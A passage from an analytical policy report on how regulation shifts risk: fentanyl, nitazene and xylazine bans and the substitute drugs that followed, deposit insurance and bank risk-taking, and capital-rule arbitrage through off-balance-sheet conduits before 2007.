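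### Where the fentanyl trade went

The evidence on the US order comes mainly from forensic laboratories, which identify the drugs that police seize. Reports of analogues that the law did not list by name fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. But the DEA had listed 11 analogues individually shortly before the order, and the later figure excludes 5,065 reports of them, according to a footnote in GAO's review. Including those reports reduces the drop to 17 percent. Most of the apparent fall therefore came from reclassifying existing analogues, though the order may have discouraged new ones.

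Death records from 28 states suggest that some sellers went back to fentanyl, which was already illegal. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl itself rose while deaths involving its analogues fell. The switch reduced the danger where fentanyl replaced carfentanil but increased it where fentanyl replaced a weaker analogue.

The evidence on China's ban comes from seizure data. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in fiscal year 2018, but only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. GAO did not attribute either change to the ban. Seizures from China had been falling for 16 months before the ban took effect, perhaps because manufacturers expected it or because the United States had improved its screening. The figures are also counts of seizures rather than doses, and officers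 often cannot tell where a drug was made.

The claim that Chinese companies switched to selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, rests mostly on the judgment of US officials. These officials had reported since at least 2018 that Mexican groups were importing more precursors, so the shift began before the ban. Court records confirm that some Chinese companies sell precursors. In 2025, for example, a New York jury convicted two employees of the Chinese company Amarvel Biotech in a case over fentanyl precursors, after an undercover DEA operation. But a conviction cannot show how much the trade grew or why. The ban probably sped up a move to Mexican production that was already under way.

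The evidence linking the 2018 order to nitazenes is weaker still. Chemists developed these opioids in the 1950s as possible painkillers but abandoned them because of the overdose risk. US laboratories first detected them in 2019. *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses* (Harris Green, 2026) quotes David Zhu, who studies the drug supply at Virginia Commonwealth University, as saying that the order "created a regulatory vacuum" for nitazenes. This is expert judgment based on timing, without an estimate of how many nitazenes would have appeared had there been no order.

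### After the nitazene bans

China controlled ten common nitazenes in 2024 and banned the whole family in July 2025. An official told China Daily that new substitutes had kept appearing despite the earlier controls. According to *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026), US laboratory reports of nitazenes almost halved in 2025. They fell from 761 to 188 in Ohio and from 190 to 85 in Florida. Several other countries had also restricted nitazenes, but the experts Moens consulted thought the Chinese controls played a big part in the decline.

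Over the same year, US reports of another family of opioids, the orphines, rose by 148, from 17 to 165. Nitazene reports fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida alone, so orphines seem to have replaced only a small share of the nitazenes. That share may have grown since. By November 2026, Tennessee had recorded 71 deaths involving orphines, and hundreds more had occurred elsewhere in the United States and in Europe.

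Moens describes one orphine, cychlorphine, as about ten times as potent as fentanyl. Kusko and Aldy (2026) say in *Cychlorphine* that it is probably at least as potent as fentanyl, but that reliable data are limited. They also warn that test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes do not detect it. Someone who checks a drug with these strips may therefore wrongly conclude that it contains no strong opioid, which raises the risk whatever cychlorphine's potency.

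A forensic alert from the Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) describes orphines as replacing nitazenes after China's ban, and the timing fits. However, orphines had reached the United States by about 2020, so the ban may have helped them spread but did not introduce them there. Harris Green notes that the HALT Fentanyl Act became law in the same month that orphines were first linked to US overdose deaths, but the Act is an unlikely cause because it continued restrictions in force since 2018.

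Nitazenes did not decline everywhere. *Nyt opioid bag stigning i narkodødsfald* (Fruergaard, 2026) reports that nitazene-related deaths in Scotland rose from 76 to 247 in 2025, though half of that year came before China's nitazene ban. China banned the orphines as a class in October 2026, and it is too early to know the effects. The evidence for the shift to orphines is moderate. Nobody has tested whether the nitazene bans raised total deaths.

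### Xylazine and medetomidine in Pennsylvania

Xylazine is a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl, and people who use the mixture can develop severe skin wounds. By 2023, nearly all the illegal fentanyl that Philadelphia tested contained it. Pennsylvania added xylazine to the state's Schedule III temporarily in June 2023 and permanently in May 2024, but kept veterinary use legal.

Philadelphia first detected medetomidine, another veterinary sedative, in April or May 2024. It is 100 to 200 times as potent as xylazine, according to the Philadelphia Department of Public Health (2025). *Suspected Medetomidine Withdrawal Syndrome Among Fentanyl-Exposed Patients* (Huo, London and colleagues) reports that 72 percent of the city's opioid samples contained medetomidine in the last four months of 2024. Over those months, the share containing xylazine fell from 98 to 31 percent.

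Doctors at three Philadelphia health systems soon saw patients whose withdrawal did not respond to the usual drugs and who had dangerously high blood pressure and heart rates. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they identified 165 such patients, of whom 150 needed intensive care and 39 needed a breathing tube. One health system could test for medetomidine and found that all 55 of its patients had been exposed.

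Visits to the city's emergency departments for drug withdrawal rose by about 1,160, from 861 in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,019 a year later. Quarterly visits for drug-related skin wounds fell by about 215, or 49 percent, from a peak of 440. The two kinds of visit are not equally serious, but so many patients needed intensive care that the new mixture was probably worse for people who survived. Overdose deaths in the city fell in 2024, so the hospital data do not show an increase in total harm.

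It is much less certain that the law caused the switch. The Bradford Era's *Xylazine bill criminalizing possession in Pa. heads to Gov. Shapiro's desk* (2024) reported that medetomidine was already turning up in samples before the governor signed the permanent law. The temporary order is a better candidate because it came almost a year earlier. But CIDRAP's *Emergence of medetomidine in New York's illicit drug supply* reports that New York also detected the drug in May 2024, which suggests a change in a supply that the two states share. The CDC's *Medetomidine in the U.S. Illegal Fentanyl Supply Increasing Risk for Overdose* (2026) shows national laboratory reports rising from 247 in 2023 to 8,233 in 2025. The evidence on the replacement drug's dangers is good, but without a comparison of states that restricted xylazine at different times, the claim that Pennsylvania's restriction caused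 the switch is only plausible.

Some Pennsylvania House Democrats drew the opposite lesson and want to restrict medetomidine too. One said of the earlier measure, "We saw it work with xylazine." That assessment covers only xylazine and leaves out the drug that replaced it. The new proposal could also affect hospitals, which use a closely related drug, dexmedetomidine, for sedation. Doctors gave dexmedetomidine to 137 of the 165 withdrawal patients. Nabarun Dasgupta, who runs a drug-checking laboratory at the University of North Carolina, warned in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Veterinary tranquilizer overtakes xylazine in North Carolina drug supply* that overly strict scheduling could seriously disrupt medical care.

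### Do bans favor stronger drugs?

Critics of drug prohibition often argue that enforcement pushes the market toward more potent drugs. The activist Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition" in 1986. A smuggler's risk depends largely on the size of the package, and a package of a stronger drug contains more doses. Suppose that a dose costs p to make, smuggling costs c per gram, and a gram contains n doses. Delivering one dose then costs

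p + c/n

A crackdown that raises c adds most to the cost of weak drugs, because n is small for them.

By the same formula, the incentive to smuggle more potent drugs weakens as potency rises. Fentanyl is about 50 times as potent as heroin, so switching to fentanyl cuts the smuggling cost per dose by 98 percent. A drug ten times as potent as fentanyl would save only another 1.8 percent of the original cost. At that point, production costs, legal status and the risk of killing customers may matter more to a seller than package size.

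The record is mixed. After the 2018 order, sellers could have moved to carfentanil, since it and fentanyl were both illegal. Instead, deaths from analogues fell while deaths from fentanyl rose. In Pennsylvania, the average purity of street fentanyl dropped from 14.2 percent in 2023 to 6.9 percent in 2025, while the supply seems to have been shrinking. This second counterexample is weaker because dealers can smuggle a drug in concentrated form and dilute it afterward.

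Other cases support the argument better. The Philadelphia Department of Public Health's *Carfentanil is increasingly detected in drug supply and overdose deaths* (2025) reports carfentanil in 1 of 313 samples in the first half of 2025 and in 77 of 364 from July to September. All 77 also contained fentanyl, so sellers may have been strengthening a diluted product. The department warned that weaker fentanyl lowers people's tolerance, which makes an unexpectedly strong dose more dangerous.

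According to *Estonia beat fentanyl, then lost to stronger drugs* (Toohey, 2026), Estonia had cut overdose deaths by more than 70 percent by 2018, after fifteen years of raids, new laws and laboratory closures. Nitazenes and cychlorphine arrived later. Even if enforcement eventually helped these stronger drugs spread, a full assessment would have to count the lives saved in the meantime. Smuggling costs favor more potent drugs, but they don't determine which drug dominates the market.

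### The cost to research

A class ban can also restrict useful substances, because a small change in structure can greatly change a drug's effect. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to heroin. Of the 31 fentanyl analogues the DEA had listed by name, five had medical uses and went into the less restrictive Schedule II. One of them, the surgical painkiller remifentanil, would have fallen under the 2018 order if it had not been listed there. However, the health department evaluated 15 substances covered by the order and found that all had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

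Anyone who studies a Schedule I drug needs approval from an institution, a state and the DEA. GAO found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study substances covered by the order. The median wait from a complete application was 56 days, with a range of 19 to 216. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that getting all the required approvals could take more than a year.

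The 28 approvals don't count scientists who never applied. One told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution lacked the staff to manage the process, and research organizations said that students and junior scientists chose other subjects. Dias and colleagues measured the lost work on anthrax, but nobody has done the same for these drugs, so the number of missed treatments is unknown. Research has continued, however. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* identifies a new nitazene as a possible treatment for pain and opioid addiction. The 2025 law that made the ban on the fentanyl class permanent also simplified registration for some researchers, including those with federal health funding.

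### The fall in deaths after 2023

US deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at about 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Kasey Vangelov and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a sudden shortage of fentanyl, based on US and Canadian government data and discussions among drug users on Reddit. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker across North America, which US policy alone would not easily explain.

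The researchers suggest that Chinese controls on precursors may have caused the shortage. Those controls differ from China's 2019 class ban, which covered fentanyl and its analogues, although its definition included some precursors. Synthetic opioid deaths kept rising after that ban, from just over 50,000 in the year to July 2020 to the 2023 peak. If Chinese action did cause the shortage, it apparently did so by restricting ingredients that were hard to replace.

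Others doubt that supply explains so much. The Cato Institute, which opposes the drug war, calls the paper excellent but also credits safer patterns of use and wider access to naloxone. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions another possible cause, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. All of these could be true alongside a shortage, and nobody has reliably separated their effects.

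Annual fentanyl deaths fell by a third from 76,000, a drop of about 25,000. If the shortage explains only a tenth of that drop, it prevented about 2,500 deaths a year, more than the number so far linked to orphines, the newest substitutes. Total overdose deaths also fell, so deaths from other drugs did not offset the drop one for one, whereas heroin deaths appear to have done so after the change to OxyContin.

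## Deposit insurance and bank risk-taking

Much of the harm from the drug laws in the last two sections came from what people used instead. With deposit insurance, which protects depositors, the danger is that banks take more risk because of the protection. It is the best-measured case of risk compensation in this report, partly because banks have published their accounts for more than a century.

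A bank lends out most of its depositors' money for long periods but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. If many ask at once, in what is called a bank run, the bank must sell its loans quickly at low prices, and even a sound bank can fail. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw as soon as others seem likely to, so fear alone can start a run. Insured depositors have no reason to hurry because they get their money back even if the bank fails. If everyone trusts the insurance, it can prevent a run without paying out anything.

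Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does with their money. Uninsured depositors can leave a reckless bank or demand higher interest, a pressure economists call market discipline. *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe* (Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt, 2001) describes moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, as the major indirect cost of deposit insurance.

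### A losing gamble that pays

Suppose a bank holds $100 million in cash, with $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners, which is its capital. The bank can keep the cash or make a risky loan that is equally likely to end up worth $120 million or $70 million. The loan is worth $95 million on average, an expected loss of $5 million. The table shows how much each party gets, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest.

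| | Bank keeps the cash | Loan succeeds | Loan fails | Average if the bank lends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank's assets | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Owners keep | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The owners can't lose more than they invested, so the gamble raises their average payoff from 10 to 15. The insurer loses 10 on average, and the depositors lose nothing.

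Without insurance, depositors who knew about the loan would expect a 50% chance of getting back only 70. They would leave their money in the bank only if it promised them 110 when the loan succeeded, since the average of 110 and 70 is 90. The owners would then keep 10 if the loan succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 5. Because the owners would bear the whole expected loss, they would keep the cash.

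An insurer could have the same effect by charging the bank 10 for making the loan. But Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt report that most schemes base their premiums entirely or largely on the amount of insured deposits, so gambling adds little or nothing to what a bank pays. An insurer can also charge for risk only if it recognizes the risk and politicians allow the charge.

If the owners have put in c million dollars, with c below 30, and depositors the rest, the gamble changes the owners' average payoff by

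½(20 + c) − c = 10 − c/2

The gain disappears when c reaches 20, which is why regulators set capital requirements. It is largest when the owners have nothing left to lose, so a failing bank has the most reason to gamble. Many American savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans, were in or near that position in the 1980s. Their losses eventually bankrupted their insurance fund, and taxpayers paid much of the bill.

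### Insured and uninsured banks in the same towns

Eight US states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before the country introduced national deposit insurance in 1933. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses these state schemes as a natural experiment. The schemes covered state-chartered banks, but federally chartered banks, called national banks, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same customers.

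Calomiris and Jaremski compared the change at insured banks with the change at national banks in the same state, because a local boom should help both. They used neighboring states without insurance to adjust for any general shift between state and national banks in the region. Their data cover nearly 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920, but the results for individual insured banks come only from Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

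Insurance increased deposits at insured banks by about 31 percent and loans by 25 percent, relative to the comparison banks. The insured banks' capital, which absorbs losses, fell by 2.6 percentage points as a share of assets, and their cash, which covers withdrawals, fell by 3.5 points.

Much of the insured banks' new money came from competing national banks. The average national bank in an insured state lost about $23,000 in deposits, while the average insured bank gained about $10,600. There were almost three state banks for every national bank, so the national banks' losses equaled roughly three-quarters of the insured banks' gains. The national banks held more cash and capital after insurance began, which would have offset some of the added risk.

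Depositors also stopped responding to warning signs. Uninsured state banks attracted fewer deposits if they had little capital, a high share of loans or a lot of foreclosed property. At insured banks, these differences had almost no effect on where people put their money.

Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and had to pass new ones. State banks there gained on national banks only when insurance began, in 1911 and 1916. This timing suggests that states did not just pass these laws when their banks were about to expand anyway.

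Insured banks took more risk when the gambles were more tempting. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War, and insured banks expanded most in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose fastest. When Calomiris and Jaremski left out the war years, the cash ratio fell by only 0.4 points instead of 3.5, although capital fell nearly as much as it did with those years included. An evaluation just before the war would have missed most of the effect on cash.

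### The collapse of the state schemes

Crop prices fell sharply after 1920, and farmers could not repay their loans. All the state insurance schemes stopped operating during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every one except Texas's. The funds were small and the states did not guarantee them. As losses grew, many of the stronger banks escaped the insurance charges by switching to federal charters, which left weaker banks to pay for the failures.

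Few states published accounts for individual banks in the 1920s, so Calomiris and Jaremski could not extend their most careful comparison to bank failures. In state totals, deposits and loans fell much further at insured banks than at uninsured ones. For failures, they rely on earlier studies, which found that insured banks failed more often in Kansas and Texas. But joining was voluntary in Kansas, and in 1908 the banks that joined already had less capital than those that stayed out, so some of the difference in failure rates there would probably have existed even without insurance.

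Two other studies partly disagree. Felipe Aldunate compared three pairs of states and found that insurance increased deposits but not risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that Aldunate used too few states and only one year before and after each law. Ching-Yi Chung and Gary Richardson did not link insurance to more bank closures during the collapse, but they did find an unusual rise before it in closures caused by mismanagement.

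The evidence is very strong that insurance made these banks take more risk, and fairly good that it led to more failures. The large losses were also due to a design that few governments would copy today. Depositors trusted the funds enough to stop checking their banks, but the funds were too weak to pay when a whole farming region got into trouble.

### Evidence from 61 countries

National governments usually back modern deposit insurance. In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit insurance, meaning a scheme set out in law, tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where the government had deregulated interest rates, where coverage was generous, and where the government rather than the private sector ran the scheme.

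Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache measured the quality of institutions with indicators such as corruption, bureaucratic delay and how well courts enforced contracts. Deposit insurance significantly increased the risk of a crisis where institutions were weak but, according to Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt, had no significant effect where they were strong, probably because competent supervisors replace the monitoring that depositors give up.

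The evidence for an average effect across all countries is weaker. The effect was significant only at the 10 percent level when the researchers recorded whether a country had insurance but not how the scheme worked. Barry Eichengreen and Carlos Arteta found that this result did not hold when they excluded developed countries.

Governments also often adopt insurance because their banks are in trouble, which can make the insurance look like the cause of the trouble. Klüh (2005), in *Safety Net Design and Systemic Risk*, tried to correct for this by comparing countries that were similarly likely to adopt a scheme. He found that explicit insurance had a moderate effect that was, if anything, stabilizing. He also points out that governments without a formal scheme often rescue depositors anyway. The cross-country studies therefore compare explicit insurance with implicit guarantees, and provide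 little evidence about what would happen if depositors expected no help.

### Calm years and crisis years

Because bank runs are rare, a study that covers only calm years will detect the extra risk from deposit insurance but miss most of the benefit. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) separated the two effects by tracking 4,109 banks in 96 countries through the calm years of 2004 to 2006 and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Its main measure of safety is the z-score, roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profits could fall before its capital ran out.

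Their estimates imply that z-scores in the calm years were about 38 percent lower in countries with deposit insurance than in countries without it, but about 25 percent higher during the crisis. Bank share prices showed the same reversal, swinging more in insured countries before the crisis and less during it.

Anginer and colleagues conclude that the overall effect was harmful because risk rose more in the calm years than it fell in the crisis. This conclusion is the weakest part of the study. The study covers three calm years and three crisis years, whereas most decades have far more calm years than crisis years. On the other hand, a little extra safety may be worth much more in a crisis, when one failure can bring down other banks. The z-score measures how close banks are to failure but not how much damage their failures cause.

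The study also counted a country as insured only if it had a formal scheme and had fully repaid depositors the last time a bank failed. The uninsured group therefore included countries that had insurance but let some depositors lose money, so the comparison is partly between generous and limited protection.

Anginer and colleagues found that the effect of unlimited deposit insurance also depended on supervision. They measured how much each bank added to the risk of the whole banking system. Where supervisors had strong powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers, unlimited insurance did not increase this risk in calm years and reduced it in the crisis. Where supervisors were weak, it increased the risk in both periods. Only about 2 percent of the observations came from countries with unlimited insurance, so the details are uncertain, but the pattern agrees with the earlier study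 of 61 countries.

### The rescue at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account. The limit is supposed to protect ordinary savers while leaving large depositors with a reason to be careful. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had an unusually large share of deposits above the limit.

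Rising interest rates in 2022 reduced the value of the bank's long-term securities. By year-end, its unrealized losses equaled 104 percent of its tier 1 capital, the main cushion against losses, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). Uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and the bank failed. On March 12, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that they would fully protect all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit.

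The failure shows a weakness in relying on depositors to monitor banks. The bank's depositors had millions at stake but reacted only after it had taken the risk, and then all at once. The FDIC calls runs "a costly form of market discipline" because they can spread to other banks and prevent an orderly closure.

The rescue also made the limit less believable. A company with $10 million in a bank now has some reason to expect the government to save it, at least if many other companies are in the same position. Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt had warned in 2001 that governments can reduce formal coverage after a crisis but find it very hard to persuade people that informal protection has ended. The rescue did not cover the bank's shareholders, but this does not remove the incentive to take risks, because the owners in the example above still gain from making the loan even though they lose everything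 when it fails.

Silicon Valley Bank took its risks before the rescue, so the rescue cannot have caused them. One event also cannot show how other banks will respond. The FDIC later considered insuring all deposits but warned that this could create too much moral hazard. Axios' *FDIC report suggest changes to the system in wake of bank failures* (2023) reports that the agency preferred higher insurance limits for business accounts used for payments such as payroll. That would protect companies that need their money every week and have little time to study a bank's accounts, while other large depositors could still lose uninsured money.

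### When protection increases total risk

Protection is most likely to increase total risk when the person it benefits chooses the risk, someone else bears the loss, and nobody monitors the choice. The state insurance schemes formally protected depositors, but they also benefited bank owners by letting them borrow from people who no longer asked about risk. The owners chose the loans, other banks and depositors paid for the failures, and state supervision was often lax.

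Changing any one of these conditions can greatly reduce the danger. Owners with enough of their own money in the bank lose by gambling, and strong supervisors can stop them from trying. Bank owners lack one reason for restraint that the drivers in Peltzman's study had, and that people who use opioids where naloxone is available also have, which is that they may die from the risks they take.

The claim that the state insurance schemes increased total risk has the highest grade of evidence, though the support is stronger for risk-taking than for bank failures. There is good evidence that modern national insurance increases risk-taking where supervision is weak, but its effect on total harm is still disputed because that depends on how many bank runs the insurance has prevented.

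## Bank capital rules and lending moved off the balance sheet

Capital requirements make a bank's owners risk more of their own money, so that gambling is less profitable for them, as in the last section's example. Owners usually want less capital than regulators do, because the same profit is a larger return on a smaller investment, and deposit insurance lets them borrow the rest of the bank's funds cheaply.

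In July 1988 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, agreed on a common minimum standard for bank capital, now known as Basel I. *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1988) required a bank's capital to equal at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A risk weight is a percentage that represents how risky a type of asset is. Ordinary business loans had a weight of 100 percent, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) gives the main US exceptions. The same amount of mortgages, weighted at 50 percent, required $4 million. Some mortgage securities from the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, weighted at 20 percent, required $1.6 million, and short-term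 government debt required no capital.

The weights are a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the risk it is meant to limit. They allowed banks to engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity to escape a rule while keeping its economic substance and risk.

### How $8 million became nothing

Instead of holding loans itself, a bank could set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy them. The conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, mainly to money market funds. Its assets typically lasted three to five years but its debt lasted 30 days or less, so it constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it.

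US regulators treated two main kinds of guarantee differently. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as covering a temporary shortage of cash, and required no capital for it if the guarantee lasted a year or less. From September 30, 2004, they counted 10 percent of the amount covered by these shorter guarantees when setting capital requirements, so a guarantee on $100 million of business loans required capital of 8 percent of $10 million, or $800,000.

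| What the bank does with $100 million of business loans | Capital required before the 2004 rule | Capital required after it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them on its balance sheet | $8 million | $8 million |
| Uses a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million | $8 million |
| Uses a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $4 million | $4 million |
| Uses a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less | $0 | $0.8 million |
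| Does the same, but adds a credit guarantee on 10 percent of the loans | $0.8 million | $1.52 million |

The last row is the most realistic, because most conduits also had a small credit guarantee.

The capital saving from liquidity guarantees was not legitimate, because banks kept most of the risk of bad loans. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) explain why in *Securitization without risk transfer*. Banks usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments above some threshold, and both tend to happen slowly. Investors whose paper matured within weeks could see trouble coming, decline to buy more and collect full repayment from the bank, leaving it with the bad assets. A liquidity guarantee therefore protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee but required at most about a tenth of the capital.

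Economists had warned that capital standards could create opportunities for this kind of arbitrage. Miller cites Robert Merton in 1995 and David Jones in 2000 among those who did. Jones worked at the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies that wrote the rules.

The regulators also had a chance to close the gap. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debt in similar vehicles, the body that sets US accounting standards told banks to put many conduits on their balance sheets, which would have triggered the full capital requirement. The regulators exempted the conduits' assets, temporarily at first and permanently in July 2004. In the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), they acknowledged that liquidity guarantees exposed banks to credit risk. They had proposed counting 20 percent of the guaranteed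 amount, but halved this after objections in seven of the 13 comment letters that it was too high. They also said 10 percent was closer to the capital banks chose to hold for this risk. The 2004 rule therefore raised the requirement slightly but prevented a much larger increase.

A second safeguard, the leverage ratio, also failed. It compared a US bank's capital with its total assets, ignoring risk weights, and the 2004 exemption did not apply to it. But under the accounting rules, a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet, and so out of the ratio, by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses. These losses were only about 0.1 percent of assets by one estimate, so the bank kept nearly all the risk of a severe loss. Most large US banks with conduits did this.

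### Who used the conduits, and who paid

Asset-backed commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Growth had stalled in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and resumed in late 2004, after the exemption. That timing is consistent with regulatory arbitrage, but a credit boom was also under way, and banks might have expanded their conduits simply because they wanted the assets.

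Acharya and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing types of guarantee at 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets relied more on liquidity guarantees. A bank whose ratio was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) lower had more liquidity-guaranteed paper, by about 10 percent of its equity, when the average bank's total was 25 percent of equity. Credit guarantees, which gave investors similar protection but saved the bank no capital, showed no such pattern. If banks with less equity had simply wanted more of the assets, the pattern should have appeared for both types of guarantee.

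In Spain and Portugal, regulators required the same capital whether a bank kept assets on its balance sheet or in a conduit, and banks there did not sponsor conduits. This is evidence from only two countries, but it fits the arbitrage explanation.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began to abandon the conduits. Within a day, the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. By December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Only 2.5 percent of the paper defaulted, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Most of the losses fell on the banks. Acharya and colleagues estimated these at between $68 billion and $204 billion by assuming loss rates of 5 to 15 percent. Share prices provide more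 direct evidence, since banks with larger conduits relative to their equity lost more value in the three days around August 9.

The capital rule failed to cover a large risk in the conduits, but it is harder to tell whether banks would have been safer with no capital rule. At the start of 2007, Citigroup had $1.88 trillion in assets, and its conduits had issued $93 billion of commercial paper. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $1.3 trillion in assets, and its conduits had issued $69 billion. Both banks had moved only about 5 percent of their business into conduits. If the capital rule made the other 95 percent 10 percent less dangerous, the conduit business would have to become 2.9 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.05 × 1.9).

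A factor of 2.9 is possible, because a conduit could lose its funding within weeks and many lost it at the same time. But without a capital rule, banks could have held the same loans with very little capital. The rule made those loans more dangerous only to the extent that it moved them from deposits and longer-term funding to 30-day commercial paper and made them harder for regulators to see. No one has estimated that effect. It was probably largest at smaller banks with large conduits, such as Germany's IKB. IKB sponsored a conduit with $17 billion of paper and needed a rescue in the summer of 2007.

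### The riskiest securities in each class

Banks could also exploit the risk weights without moving loans off their balance sheets. The standard version of Basel II, the accord's successor, gave a 20 percent weight to all securities backed by pools of loans and rated from AAA to AA-. A bank could therefore buy the riskiest security in that range and hold no more capital than it would for the safest.

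In *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*, Efing (2016) tested this with records of every such security German banks held from 2007 to 2012. Among securities with the same risk weight, an extra percentage point of yield nearly doubled the chance that a bank close to the 8 percent minimum capital ratio would buy a security. Banks with ratios above 17 percent showed no such preference. The securities that thinly capitalized banks bought promised roughly four times as much return on the required capital, and nine months later more of the underlying loans had fallen behind on payments.

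Efing accepts that this correlation does not prove that the rule caused the behavior, since reckless managers might choose both thin capital and risky securities. But then the plain ratio of equity to total assets should also predict which banks bought the riskiest securities, and only the regulatory ratio did. The regulatory ratio therefore overstated safety most at the banks with the least capital to spare. This is good evidence of an offset, though Efing does not compare these banks with banks not subject to a capital rule.

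American regulators may have encouraged similar choices in 2001, when they cut the risk weight on top-rated private mortgage securities from at least 50 percent to 20 percent. Miller found that large banks that packaged loans into securities held more of these securities after the change, and that banks with more of them moved closer to insolvency from early 2008. He does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

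### Measuring how much lending moves

Few studies of displacement in any field estimate the displaced share, d. The best estimate for banking comes from Britain, where the regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank, from 8 to 23 percent. Branches of foreign banks in Britain followed their home countries' rules, so they could take over business from British-regulated banks.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used data from 1998 to 2007 on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. The regulator based its decisions mostly on how a bank was organized and managed rather than on its recent lending, which makes the changes close to a natural experiment. When higher requirements reduced lending growth at regulated banks by 1 percent, lending growth at foreign branches in the same lines of business rose by about 3 percent. The branches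 were much smaller, with average lending of £0.63 billion compared with £9.5 billion, but there were more of them. The displaced share is therefore

d ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

For every £100 million that regulated banks stopped lending, foreign branches lent about £33 million more. By the first section's formula, the displaced loans would have to be three times as dangerous as the original ones to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, since the branches' home countries typically required 8 percent capital, and British-regulated banks faced an average requirement of 11 percent. Aiyar and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. If 60 percent of the lost lending were replaced, the displaced loans would have to be about 1.7 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. The formula also leaves out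 the benefit of regulated banks having more capital behind the loans they kept.

The evidence on lending abroad is more informative about the hazard ratio, k. In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011) studied business lending in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking industry. They compared towns in the same country whose main banks came from different home countries. One Czech town's main bank might belong to Belgium's KBC, and another's to Austria's Erste. If strict rules at home made banks cautious everywhere, risky-looking firms should have found credit harder to get in towns where the main bank's home rules were strict.

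In the published version of their study, Ongena, Popov and Udell report that tighter limits on what banks could do at home were associated with laxer lending abroad. Higher capital requirements were too, but "to a lesser degree". The effects were stronger where supervision at home was less efficient. The data did not show which bank had approved or refused a loan, so the researchers had to infer this from location. They also did not measure how much lending moved.

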